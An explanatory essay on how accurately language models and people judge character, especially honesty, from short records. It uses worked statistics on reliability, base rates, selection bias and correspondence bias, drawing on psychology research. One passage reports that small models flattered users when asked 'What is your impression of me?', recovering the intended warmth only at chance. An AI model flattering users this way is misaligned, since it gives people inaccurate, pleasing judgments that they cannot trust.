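# How reliably language models infer a person's character from short records of behaviour

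## What a judgment of character claims and how it can be checked

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. When given a few posts, interview answers or reported acts and asked whether the person behind them is honest, kind or dangerous, they usually produce an answer. Psychologists study these answers as a possible substitute for personality questionnaires. Employers, governments and AI companies have practical uses for them, such as screening applicants or looking for people who might do harm. How often the answers are right depends partly on what counts as a correct judgment of character, which is harder to settle than it may seem.

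Take an invented employee, Dana, whose personnel file has three entries:

- In March, Dana submitted an expense claim nineteen days late.
- In April, Dana found a wallet in the office car park and handed it in with the cash still inside.
- In May, a colleague complained that Dana had taken credit for work the two of them had shared.

A reader can conclude little about Dana's honesty. The late claim could be due to disorganisation, a busy month or an attempt to get something doubtful past the accounts department, and nothing in the entry makes one explanation more likely than the others. The wallet is better evidence, because a dishonest person would have been tempted to keep the cash, though it matters whether anyone was watching. Readers tend to overlook such circumstances and explain an act by the person's traits, a habit psychologists call correspondence bias. The complaint is evidence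 of what a colleague said, so it counts against Dana only if the colleague was right, and people who share work often disagree in good faith about who did it.

So a careful reader could say that Dana acted honestly once in April and that someone has since alleged something less admirable. "Dana is honest" goes much further, because it makes a claim about situations the file does not cover, such as a tax return, an awkward question from a client, or another lost wallet.

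### Traits, moral character and trustworthiness

The three entries are the record, the material a judge has to go on. "Honest" names a trait, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Moral character is the set of traits that bear on right and wrong, such as honesty, fairness and concern for others. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews the psychological research, also includes thoughts and feelings, so two people who return the same wallet may differ in character if one of them did it only for the reward. Some philosophers have doubted that people have stable moral traits at all. The chapter concludes that the evidence no longer supports such radical doubt, but how much three acts reveal about a trait is a separate, statistical question.

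Trustworthiness is how far a person deserves to be relied on. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions without being able to monitor or control them. It identifies three qualities in the other person that encourage trust, and trustworthiness is usually divided into these three. Competence, which the paper calls ability, is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, beyond any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. Each quality is a matter of degree and can vary separately from the others. For example, a skilled accountant may be indifferent to a client's interests.

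In this model, Dana's late claim bears mainly on competence at paperwork and the wallet on integrity. The complaint, if true, bears on integrity and on benevolence towards one colleague. A single trustworthiness score would combine these qualities, but a manager choosing someone to hold the petty cash needs to weigh them differently from one choosing a mentor. Mayer and colleagues define the three qualities as the trusting person perceives them, because they wanted to explain why people trust. Their definitions leave open whether that perception is correct, which is what matters to Dana.

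### Why most research measures something else

Personality psychologists mostly describe people by the Big Five traits. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), a test of language models on this task, summarises them as openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). Honesty is not one of the five, but a rival scheme called HEXACO adds it as a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed.

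Most studies of language models use the five and leave out the sixth. This is partly because personality psychologists long avoided moral character as too "value-laden" for science, as *Moral Character* recounts. The Big Five also come with short, well-tested questionnaires, one of them only ten items long. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that moral character is also harder to measure. People broadly agree on what extraversion consists of, but they disagree about which acts are good and how much kindness makes up for how much dishonesty. Extraversion is also easy to see and people feel little shame about it, so a person's own rating, a friend's rating and observed behaviour tend to agree. Lies are harder to spot because an observer has to know the truth and notice that someone is misrepresenting it.

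Agreeableness and conscientiousness overlap with moral character. In *What is the moral person like?* (2024), people who saw themselves as having good character, and whose acquaintances agreed, tended to score higher on both traits and on honesty-humility. Still, a model's ability to detect sociability in someone's prose doesn't show whether it can detect fraud, and much of the research on language models concerns more visible traits such as sociability.

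### How a language model turns a record into a score

To get a rating from a language model, someone writes an instruction, such as "Rate this person's honesty from 1 to 5", and pastes the record below it. The model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and software picks among the likely ones, producing an answer such as "4". Under a low "temperature", a setting that favours the most probable text, the same input will usually give the same number. The model can also produce a label instead of a number. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had models read a message and choose between words such as "warm" and "cold" for its author. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used people's streams of thought and video diaries. According to *Say what's on your mind*, the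 University of Michigan's account of that research, the models answered personality questions as each person would have answered them.

All of these uses are zero-shot, meaning the model gets an instruction and no worked examples. Older systems were fitted to thousands of texts whose writers had filled in a questionnaire. A zero-shot score of "4" isn't fitted to any such data. It reflects whatever associations between language and character the model picked up in training, and small changes in the instruction can affect it a good deal. Deas and McKeown had three small models write messages in the voice of, for example, a friendly or an unfriendly user, and then asked the same models for their impression of the writer. When the question was about "the author of the following text", one model recovered the intended warmth 81% of the time. When the writer seemed to be asking ("What is your impression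 of me?"), the same model did so only 52% of the time, which is about chance, because the models tended strongly towards compliments.

### What there is to check a score against

To check whether a "4" for Dana is right, a researcher needs a criterion, which is an outside measure to compare it with. The four common kinds each have a serious weakness when the trait is moral.

Self-report is the cheapest and most common check. The person fills in a questionnaire, and the researcher compares the answers with the model's score. This works tolerably well for extraversion, but dishonest people may lie about their honesty. For example, one item on the HEXACO questionnaire concerns whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if certain never to be caught, and someone who would has good reason to deny it. The problem is worse when respondents have something to gain. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite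 a comparison in which job applicants rated themselves half a standard deviation higher on sincerity, and 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness, than people answering for research. If the scores follow a bell curve, the fairness gap puts the average applicant above about 80% of the research group.

There is reason to doubt that everyone exaggerates equally, and unequal exaggeration can change how people rank against each other. Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, had prisoners compare themselves with people outside prison. The prisoners rated themselves above average on every moral and social quality in the study except obedience to the law, on which they rated themselves average. Sun and Schwitzgebel worry that better people may even rate themselves lower than worse people do, because they hold higher standards, notice more of their own failings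 or think it immodest to boast. A study that scores a language model against self-ratings would therefore mark it correct for rating a liar as honest if the liar claimed to be, and wrong for rating the liar as dishonest.

Reports by people who know the person avoid some of this. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, found that friends, relatives and acquaintances agree to some degree with the person and with one another about the person's moral character. But informants see only part of the person's life, and the person usually chooses them. Their reports are often more flattering than the person's own. The best informant would know the person well without especially liking them, and such people are scarce. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, a survey of pairs who knew each other well, people judged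 their partners' honesty-humility with reasonable accuracy but also projected their own level of morality onto them.

Observed conduct may be a good criterion for a narrow question. If an employer wants to know who will file false expense claims, for example, audited claims are a good criterion. Conduct is a less dependable measure of honesty in general, because the acts that are easy to observe, such as misreporting a coin flip for a small prize in a laboratory, may be weak evidence of how people behave elsewhere. The more revealing acts are rare or well hidden. Even a clear act can be hard to interpret without knowing the motive. Sun and Schwitzgebel mention a study of online workers who could keep a bonus or give it away, a choice researchers often treat as a test of selfishness; 47% gave financial need as their main motive for keeping it.

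The remaining option is to have strangers read the same record and rate the person. Many datasets for testing language models use such ratings as labels, because online workers can supply thousands of them quickly. People form impressions from very brief samples of behaviour, which psychologists call thin slices, but many strangers can share a mistaken impression, and some experiments leave no way to check. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with human participants on decisions about managers, borrowers, babysitters and others, described as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. The models were more consistent than the people and distinguished more sharply between the three qualities, while the people tended to form one overall impression of someone as good or bad. Since the borrowers and babysitters were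 invented, nobody can say which set of judgments was closer to the truth.

### Repeatability, consensus and accuracy

Reports on these systems often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. Repeatability means that a judge gives the same judgment when shown the same record again. Consensus means that different judges agree. Accuracy means that judgments match a criterion that reflects what the person is like or does.

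An invented example shows how much they can differ. Two models rate the honesty of four employees from their files. Both models have learned to give lower ratings for late paperwork. Payroll has accidentally overpaid each employee ten times, and there is a record of how often each one reported it.

| Employee | Late claims in file | Model A, first run | Model A, second run | Model B | Overpayments reported, of 10 |
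|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Dev | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Model A gives the same scores every time it is run. Model B gives lower scores but ranks the employees in almost the same order (the correlation between the two is 0.97). The correlation between either model's scores and the conduct an employer would care about is exactly zero. Ben, whom both models rank second, kept quiet about more than half of the overpayments. Running the models again, or adding a third that treats paperwork the same way, would make the scores look more trustworthy without making them more accurate.

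Real results can show a similar, though less extreme, gap between consistency and accuracy. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave models transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent experiences, and compared the models' scores with a Big Five questionnaire from the same session. One model's repeated trait scores agreed at between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three different models agreed with one another at between 0.54 and 0.76 when they gave trait scores directly. Yet no correlation with people's own answers was higher than 0.27. Language models don't always show this gap, since Wright and colleagues found much closer agreement with self-reports, at least as good as the usual agreement between people and those who know them. Still, a vendor who advertises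 consistent scores hasn't yet shown that they are correct.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers usually report accuracy as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the judgments and the criterion rise together in a perfect straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0, high judgments tend to go with low criterion scores. When both measures follow a bell curve, r is the fraction of a judgment's distance from the mean that carries over, on average, to the criterion. If r is 0.3, people whom the model places one standard deviation above the mean are, on average, 0.3 of a standard deviation above it on the criterion.

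A more intuitive number is the share of people judged above the median who really are above it. For two normally distributed measures that share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. The reason is geometrical. A criterion score can be written as r times the judgment plus an independent random part. Plot the judgment on one axis and the random part on the other, both in standard units, and people scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. Those judged above the median fill half of the circle, 180 degrees. Those truly above it fill another half, tilted away from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. For r = 0.3 the tilt is about 72.5 degrees, which leaves an overlap of 107.5 degrees out of 180, or 60%.

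Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An r of 0.5 raises that to 67%, and an r of 0.9 to only 86%. Extreme scores are somewhat more reliable. If r is 0.3, a person whom the model places two standard deviations above the mean has about a 74% chance of being above the median, compared with 56% for someone placed half a standard deviation above the mean. Far more people score around half a standard deviation above the mean than around two.

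Suppose an employer uses a model whose r is 0.3 to score 1,000 applicants for honesty, and rejects the lower half. About 200 of the 500 rejected belong in the upper half, and about 200 of the 500 who remain belong in the lower. These figures assume that the model's r was measured against honesty itself. If it was measured against a questionnaire, about 60% of those who remain are people who say they are more honest than most.

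## How much a few acts can reveal

How much a few acts can reveal about a person's character depends on how consistently people behave. If people who cheat on one occasion are often honest on the next, even a perfect account of the first occasion will tell a human or machine judge little about the second. Psychologists have been measuring this consistency for about a century, and one of the earliest and largest studies concerned honesty.

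### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, began their Character Education Inquiry in 1924 and published it in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. Fairchild (2006), in a dissertation on the inquiry's influence on American schools, reports that 10,865 pupils each spent about four hours on the tests for the volume on deceit. They came from 23 groups, ranging from an orphanage to private schools for well-off families.

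The tests had to tempt children without making them suspicious. In one, the children took a vocabulary test and the researchers copied the papers. At a later class the children marked their own originals with an answer key, and the researchers compared these with the copies to see whether any answers had been changed. In another, the children had to complete a block puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of doing that three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to be left over from a puzzle the class wasn't using. The children returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seat, so they could tell whose dimes were missing. They tested lying partly by asking the children whether they had cheated.

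Many children who cheated on one test were honest on another. The average correlation between two different honesty tests was only a little above 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a unified trait. They thought a child's conduct depended mainly on the situation, what the child had learned in similar situations, and whether the child saw what the act implied. They compared conduct to a boy's vocabulary, which changes between Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley. They also advised adults to look into a child's home, companions and other disadvantages before deciding how much to blame the child for a dishonest act.

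Hartshorne and May's conclusion was stronger than their data supported. A correlation of 0.2 is low but not zero, and people have different motives for peeping at a puzzle and pocketing a dime. Hartshorne and May themselves said they had measured deception only in the kinds of situation they studied.

### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's reply

Other researchers found similar results for other traits. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals. He wanted to see whether boys who were outgoing in one situation were also outgoing in others. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

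Walter Mischel collected findings of this kind in his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, and argued that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), he recalled that most personality psychologists read the book as an attack on their whole field.

Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply in 1979. He argued that a single act is a poor measurement, much as a single exam question is a poor test of mathematics, because mood, luck and the details of the occasion all affect it. Over many acts these influences tend to cancel out, leaving stable differences between people. Mischel accepted this, agreeing that some people are more punctual or more sociable than others on the whole, but objected that averaging discards information. Suppose one man bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those with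 power over him, while another does the reverse. Their average aggressiveness could be identical, but anyone choosing a manager would want to know which of them bullies subordinates.

Mischel's own studies found patterns of this kind. At a college in the American Midwest, students' conscientiousness varied a good deal between types of situation but was stable over time within each type. In a later study at a summer camp, a child's aggression when teased by other children did not strongly predict that child's aggression when warned by an adult.

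So the two sides largely agreed about the data but disagreed about what a description of someone should predict. An average is useful to an employer who cares about someone's conduct over many years and duties. But if an employer wants to know whether petty cash is safe with Dana, the invented employee with three entries on file, the employer would learn more from how Dana has handled cash before.

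Recent work on dishonesty supports this distinction. The University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) reports that Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues tested 1,916 people up to three times over a period of up to three years. In each task, people could gain by claiming a win that nobody could check. Some people really did win, so the researchers could not tell who had lied and used a new statistical model to estimate consistency. Consistency was strong in most cases, even when they changed the task or replaced money with a chance to avoid tedious work. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann explains that earlier studies had compared very different situations, while hers compared situations with a shared structure. She still warns against generalising too freely from one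 situation to another.

Correlations between less similar measures remain low. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people sorted balls under a rule that cost them money to obey, and about a week later they reported the result of a die roll. The more they had obeyed the rule, the lower the rolls they reported, with a correlation of −0.29. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.5. *What Deters Crime?* compared cheating on a die task with how likely people said they were to break various laws. The correlation was 0.08 across five countries, though it reached 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, where students accounted for the result. A correlation of 0.20 is therefore a reasonable figure to use for two different acts that both bear on honesty, but it is probably too low for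 two acts in nearly identical situations.

### What averaging adds

Epstein's argument has a precise form. Suppose a person's score on any one act is T + E, where T is the person's trait and E is everything else that affected the act. Let t be the variance of T across people and e the variance of E. If the E's for different acts are unrelated, two acts have only T in common, and the correlation between them is

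ρ = t / (t + e).

Averaging n acts leaves T unchanged and divides the variance of E by n. If someone takes two such averages, each from n different acts, the correlation between them is t / (t + e/n). Dividing top and bottom by t + e and rearranging gives

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. Psychologists call R the reliability of the average. The correlation between the average and the trait is √R, and the correlation between the average and one further act is √(R × ρ). The results for ρ = 0.20 are as follows.

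| Acts averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

The third column supports Epstein. If the scores follow a bell curve and a judge makes perfect use of one act, 65% of the people the judge places above the median on the trait will actually be above it. With ten acts, the figure is 82%. The last column supports Mischel, since even an unlimited number of acts would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the next one. A judge could therefore know exactly how honest someone is in general and still often be wrong about what they will do on a particular occasion.

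These are best-case limits, because the formula assumes that the acts are a fair sample of the situations in question and that the judge knows what happened in each. Ten expense claims sample only one kind of situation, so they reveal more about how someone handles expense claims than about their honesty in general. Dana's file contains only one directly observed honest or dishonest act, the returned wallet, so Dana belongs in the top row.

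### Why one theft can outweigh many honest acts

Averaging gives every act the same weight, but some acts are much better evidence than others. Under Bayes' rule, a judge who learns of an act should multiply the prior odds that the person has a trait by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act among people with the trait divided by its probability among people without the trait.

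Suppose 10% of employees are prone to theft. Given a good opportunity, a prone employee steals 30% of the time and anyone else 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 employees who each have one opportunity, 30 of the 100 prone ones steal, as do 9 of the other 900. Of the 39 who steal, 30 are prone, so a single theft raises the probability that an employee is prone from 10% to 77%. Of the 961 who don't steal, 70 are prone, so a single honest act lowers that probability only from 10% to 7%.

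The difference arises because theft is rare among ordinary employees, while honesty on any one occasion is common in both groups. Experiments also show that people give bad acts extra weight, but in this example a rational judge would too.

A good act can be stronger evidence than a bad one when the good act is the unusual one. Suppose 90% of theft-prone people would keep a wallet full of cash they found with nobody watching, and so would 40% of everyone else. If the probability that someone is theft-prone starts at 10%, keeping the wallet raises it to 20%, while handing it in lowers it to about 2%. The philosopher John Doris argues in *Character and Consistency* that being gregarious where nearly everyone would be is little evidence of extraversion, and that conduct reveals more in situations that make it difficult, where people differ.

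This is also why ignoring the situation can cause large errors. Suppose the theft took place during severe hardship, when employees who are not prone to theft would steal 10% of the time instead of 1%. Then 90 of the 900 who are not prone to theft steal, along with 30 of the 100 who are, and the theft raises the probability that an employee is prone to theft only to 25%. A judge who overlooks the hardship arrives at 77%, about three times the correct figure. If hardship also doubled the prone group's rate to 60%, the correct figure would be 40%. Nobody knows these numbers exactly for a real employee, but any judge who calls someone a thief by nature is assuming something about how often other people would have done the same.

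A second theft is hard to interpret because the first may have helped cause it. The six experiments in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found that repeated transgressions can lead people into continuous cheating. If the two thefts were independent, the second would raise the probability that the person is prone to stealing from 77% to 99%. But if anyone who has stolen once is equally likely to steal again, whether prone to it or not, the probability stays at 77%.

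### Rare dangers and false alarms

The 10% starting point had a large effect on those results, and for serious dangers the true figure is usually far lower. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in a population of a million is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
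| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 people flagged, or 1.8%, are dangerous. The test classifies 95% of the population correctly, but calling everyone harmless would classify 99.9% correctly.

Someone the test flags is almost 18 times as likely to be dangerous as a person picked at random. That might justify a closer look if it took few resources and did no harm, but it would not justify dismissing or detaining anyone. For half the flagged people to be dangerous, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless people. The same test would be right more often in a group with more dangerous people. If 1 person in 10 were dangerous, it would be right about two-thirds of those it flagged. A vendor's accuracy figures from such a group would greatly overstate how often a flag is right in the general population.

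Kahneman and Tversky (1972) found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that both naive and sophisticated participants tended to predict whichever outcome best matched their impression of a case, with little regard for how common that outcome was. Someone whose posts resemble those of a violent person may therefore seem likely to be violent, even though far more harmless people than violent ones write such posts.

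### Records that someone chose to keep

So far the judge has seen either every relevant act or a fair sample of them, but real files seldom contain either. Dana's file contains one late expense claim and none of the punctual ones, presumably because nobody writes notes about those. Similarly, many systems that refer people for investigation start from a complaint.

Selecting which acts go into a record can greatly change a judgment. Suppose the employee who stole once, in ordinary circumstances, had ten other opportunities to steal and didn't. If the occasions are independent, a judge who knows about all eleven should put the probability of theft-proneness at about 9%, slightly below the starting estimate. A judge who sees only the theft will put it at 77%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the record they had, but the second has treated a selected act as if it were the only one.

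Counting complaints has a similar problem. A receptionist who deals with 1,000 visitors a year might offend four of them, while an accountant who deals with 100 clients offends two. If everyone who takes offence complains, the receptionist has twice as many complaints on file, although the accountant is five times as likely to offend any given person. Anyone comparing them fairly needs to know how many encounters went well, and complaint files rarely include that.

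People also choose what goes into some of their records, so a social media profile is usually more flattering than a complaint file. They choose their situations too. In three experiments with 2,124 participants, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021), in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, let people choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose the task that allowed cheating reported more correct guesses than people randomly assigned to it. The theft rate among people who sought out a job with unsupervised cash may therefore overstate how often others would steal in the same job.

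A longer file doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because errors average out only when they have separate causes. Suppose ten colleagues each write one entry about every employee, and 20% of the variance in each entry reflects the trait while the rest is independent error. As in the earlier table, the ten entries together have a reliability of 0.71 and correlate with the trait at 0.85. If one manager instead writes all ten, and a quarter of the error comes from how much the manager likes each employee, any two entries correlate at 0.40 instead of 0.20. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the ten a reliability of 0.87, but their correlation with the trait falls to 0.66. The reliability is higher because it includes any influence shared by all the entries, which here means the manager's likes and dislikes as well as the trait. Even a thousand entries by this manager would raise the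 correlation with the trait only to 0.71.

The same problem arises when several judges read one file, because mistakes they share don't cancel out as unrelated mistakes tend to. In the payroll example, the two models shared the mistake of giving low ratings for late paperwork. In the earlier example of a million people, a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would reduce the number flagged from 50,850 to about 3,300, of whom 810, or 24%, would be dangerous. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would flag the same 50,850 people.

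## How accurately people judge strangers

People behave inconsistently and records are selective, which limits the accuracy of even a judge who uses a record perfectly. Human judges also make mistakes, which psychologists have measured for decades by showing people a little about a stranger and asking what the stranger is like. The results are a natural standard for language models, since a model that judges character poorly may still do it as well as the person it would replace. Researchers have also used several of the experimental designs to test models.

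### Inferring traits without being asked

In *When Are Social Judgments Made?* (1984), Laraine Winter and James Uleman asked people to memorise sentences, such as one about a librarian who carries an old woman's groceries across the street, without mentioning personality. Participants later tried to write the sentences down. For some sentences they were given a trait that the act implied, such as "helpful", for others a word linked to the subject matter, such as "books", and for the rest no prompt. They recalled much more with the trait words than with no prompt, and about as much as with the linked words, even though "helpful" has little to do with librarians or groceries.

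Winter and Uleman relied on encoding specificity, a principle from memory research which holds that a prompt helps someone remember an event if the person stored the two together. If the word "helpful" prompts a reader to recall a sentence, the reader presumably thought "helpful" while reading it.

The prompt "helpful" could remind a reader of a sentence about groceries even if they inferred nothing when they read it, because it makes them think of things helpful people do. Todorov and Uleman (2002), in *Spontaneous trait inferences are bound to actors' faces*, used a design that avoids this problem. Participants memorised faces, each shown for five seconds with a sentence about something the person had done. They then saw each face again with a trait word and said whether that word had appeared in the sentence. They wrongly remembered seeing a trait word more often when the person's act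 had implied the trait than when the trait was unrelated to the act, or when the implied trait appeared with another familiar face. This happened even for acts they could no longer recall.

*Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 86 publications and 13,630 participants. It excluded studies of the 1984 type because of criticisms of the method. The average difference between a participant's responses to implied traits and to comparison words was 0.59 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 72% of participants responded in the expected direction. The effect was larger in false-memory tests (0.75) than in tests given straight after each sentence (0.38). The researchers expected it to be weaker in China and Japan than in Europe and North America, but found no significant difference.

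In *Spontaneous Trait Inferences on Social Media*, participants formed impressions of people from ordinary status updates without being asked to. Goren and Todorov found in *Two faces are better than one* that people could also associate a trait with the face of someone who had nothing to do with the behaviour that implied it, even when the instructions made this clear.

None of these experiments measures accuracy, because the librarian was invented and nobody could check whether the person was helpful. Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, also found that people infer passing mental states at least as much as they infer traits. Someone who reads that a man slammed a door may think that he is angry at that moment and also that he is an aggressive person, which is a prediction about how he will behave.

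### When the situation explains the act

Readers can seriously misjudge a person when they attribute behaviour to character and neglect the circumstances. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read a short essay about Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Some students were told that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned it.

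| | Writer chose the side | Instructor assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| Essay supporting Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Essay opposing Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Gap | 42.2 | 21.2 |

If every student would have argued whichever side the instructor assigned, supporters and opponents were equally likely to write a given assigned essay. Under Bayes' rule, the side it took should then not have changed a reader's estimate of the student's own view. Readers still gave assigned essays about half the weight they gave essays whose side the student had chosen. Some of that weight may be reasonable, since people may argue more convincingly for what they believe.

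Daniel Gilbert and Patrick Malone, in *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), identified four causes of such errors:

- **The judge doesn't know about the situation.** A manager who reads that Dana's expense claim was nineteen days late may not know that the claims system was down.
- **The judge knows about the situation but underestimates its power.** A reader may imagine that a real opponent of Castro would have refused the assignment or written a feeble essay.
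- **The situation changes how the act looks.** Someone who knows that a man is at a funeral may see an ambiguous expression as deep grief, and then conclude that he is an unusually emotional person.
- **The judge doesn't finish correcting a first impression.** People often infer the trait first and allow for the situation afterwards, which takes effort.

Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull tested the last explanation in *On Cognitive Busyness* (1988). Participants watched a silent video of a woman who looked anxious, with captions indicating that she was discussing either embarrassing or pleasant topics. Participants who only watched made allowances for the embarrassing topics when they judged how anxious she was in general. Those who also had to memorise the topics made much less allowance, even though they had the explanation for her behaviour in mind the whole time. Telling a judge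 about the situation may therefore not be enough, because it directly addresses only the first of the four causes.

Bertram Malle's *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) combined 173 studies of a related idea, that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by traits. The average difference was close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations depending on how he calculated it, which some readers may mistake for disproof of the earlier findings. The expected pattern appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones, as it would if people were protecting their self-image.

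Malle's result concerns whether the person acting and an observer explain an act differently. Correspondence bias means giving the situation too little weight in an explanation. Suppose the claims system really was down, but Dana and a colleague both blame Dana's disorganisation. Their explanations don't differ, and both have made the mistake. Malle's finding is therefore compatible with that of Jones and Harris, whose readers judged only other people.

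### What a few minutes of behaviour reveal

People can judge strangers somewhat accurately from a few minutes of behaviour. In *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) combined 38 independent results from studies in which judges saw, heard or read no more than five minutes of a person's behaviour. The average correlation between the judgments and an outside criterion was 0.39. For judges who had only a transcript, which is closest to what a language model usually gets, the average was 0.29 across six results, though the differences between kinds of material were not statistically significant.

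Ambady and Rosenthal translated a correlation of 0.39 into being right nearly 70% of the time. That figure fits cases where the quality being judged has two equally common outcomes. If the judgments and the quality both follow a bell curve, 63% of the people judged above the median would really be above it.

One person's judgment is likely to be worse than this, because the typical study averaged the ratings of a group and the median number of judges was 37. If a single judge's ratings correlate with the criterion at v, and any two judges' ratings correlate with each other at ρ, the average of k judges correlates with the criterion at

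v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, for example, and a group of 37 reaches 0.39, its members individually reach only about 0.18. An employer who replaces one interviewer with a model should compare the model with the individual figure.

Longer observation did not reliably make judgments more accurate. The correlation was 0.33 for clips under half a minute and 0.45 for clips of four to five minutes, but it did not rise steadily in between and the trend was not significant. Murphy (2014) notes that many studies have since found short and longer clips similarly informative in some domains. The 1992 comparison is weak evidence that length never matters, because it compared different studies with different things to predict. There is also reason to expect small gains, since four more minutes of the same conversation show the person in the same situation, whereas Seymour Epstein's argument for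 averaging assumed acts from separate occasions.

*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* (Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe, 2022) examined 196 applicants to a German medical school, who each went through eight five-minute interviews and role plays. Within 30 seconds of an applicant entering the room, and before the task began, raters recorded whether the person seemed suited to studying medicine. These first impressions correlated at 0.49 with the performance ratings that followed. Both weakly predicted how well the admitted students did on communication tests 18 months later, and combining them predicted no better than either alone.

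### Why this is not evidence about moral character

The 38 results behind the 0.39 covered hardly any moral traits. Ambady and Rosenthal left out studies that used self-reports or ratings by peers. The remaining criteria included supervisors' ratings of therapists, students' ratings of teachers, depression in patients, and whether a speaker was addressing a man or a woman. In a later study, *Half a Minute* (1993), strangers' ratings of 13 university teachers from silent clips correlated at 0.76 with students' end-of-term evaluations. The clips may have shown which teachers would be popular, but nobody checked whether the teachers were honest or fair.

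Sixteen of the 38 results concerned lying, with an average correlation of 0.31. But in a common version of these experiments, the researchers told people to describe someone they liked, and then to pretend to dislike that person. A judge who spots the pretence has detected a lie but not necessarily a dishonest person, because an honest volunteer who follows the instructions will also lie.

Individual judges are also poor at the narrower task of detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review covering more than 24,000 judges, found that people without special aids classified 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. When half the statements are lies, this accuracy is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08 between people's judgements and the truth.

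Ambady and Rosenthal called it "unrealistic" to expect brief observations to predict most outcomes. They thought such observations worked best for traits that are easy to see and involve emotion or dealings with other people, such as warmth, anxiety and dominance.

### Which traits strangers can see

David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, set out in *On the Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (1995), explains why some traits are easier to judge than others. For a judgment to be accurate for the right reasons, four things have to happen:

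1. The person does something relevant to the trait.
2. The act is available to the judge, who is present or has a record of it.
3. The judge notices it.
4. The judge interprets it correctly.

The stages multiply, so failure at any one prevents an accurate judgment. Even if each stage preserved 80% of the possible accuracy, only 41% would be left after all four. Judgments of talkativeness at a party pass every stage within minutes. Judgments of honesty often fail at the first stage, because most conversations give nobody a reason to lie or steal. When someone does steal, the judgment usually fails at the second stage, because thieves try not to be seen.

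Dana's wallet incident passed the first stage because keeping the cash was a real temptation, and the second because someone recorded it. A manager reading the file then has to notice the entry and work out whether anyone was watching Dana at the time.

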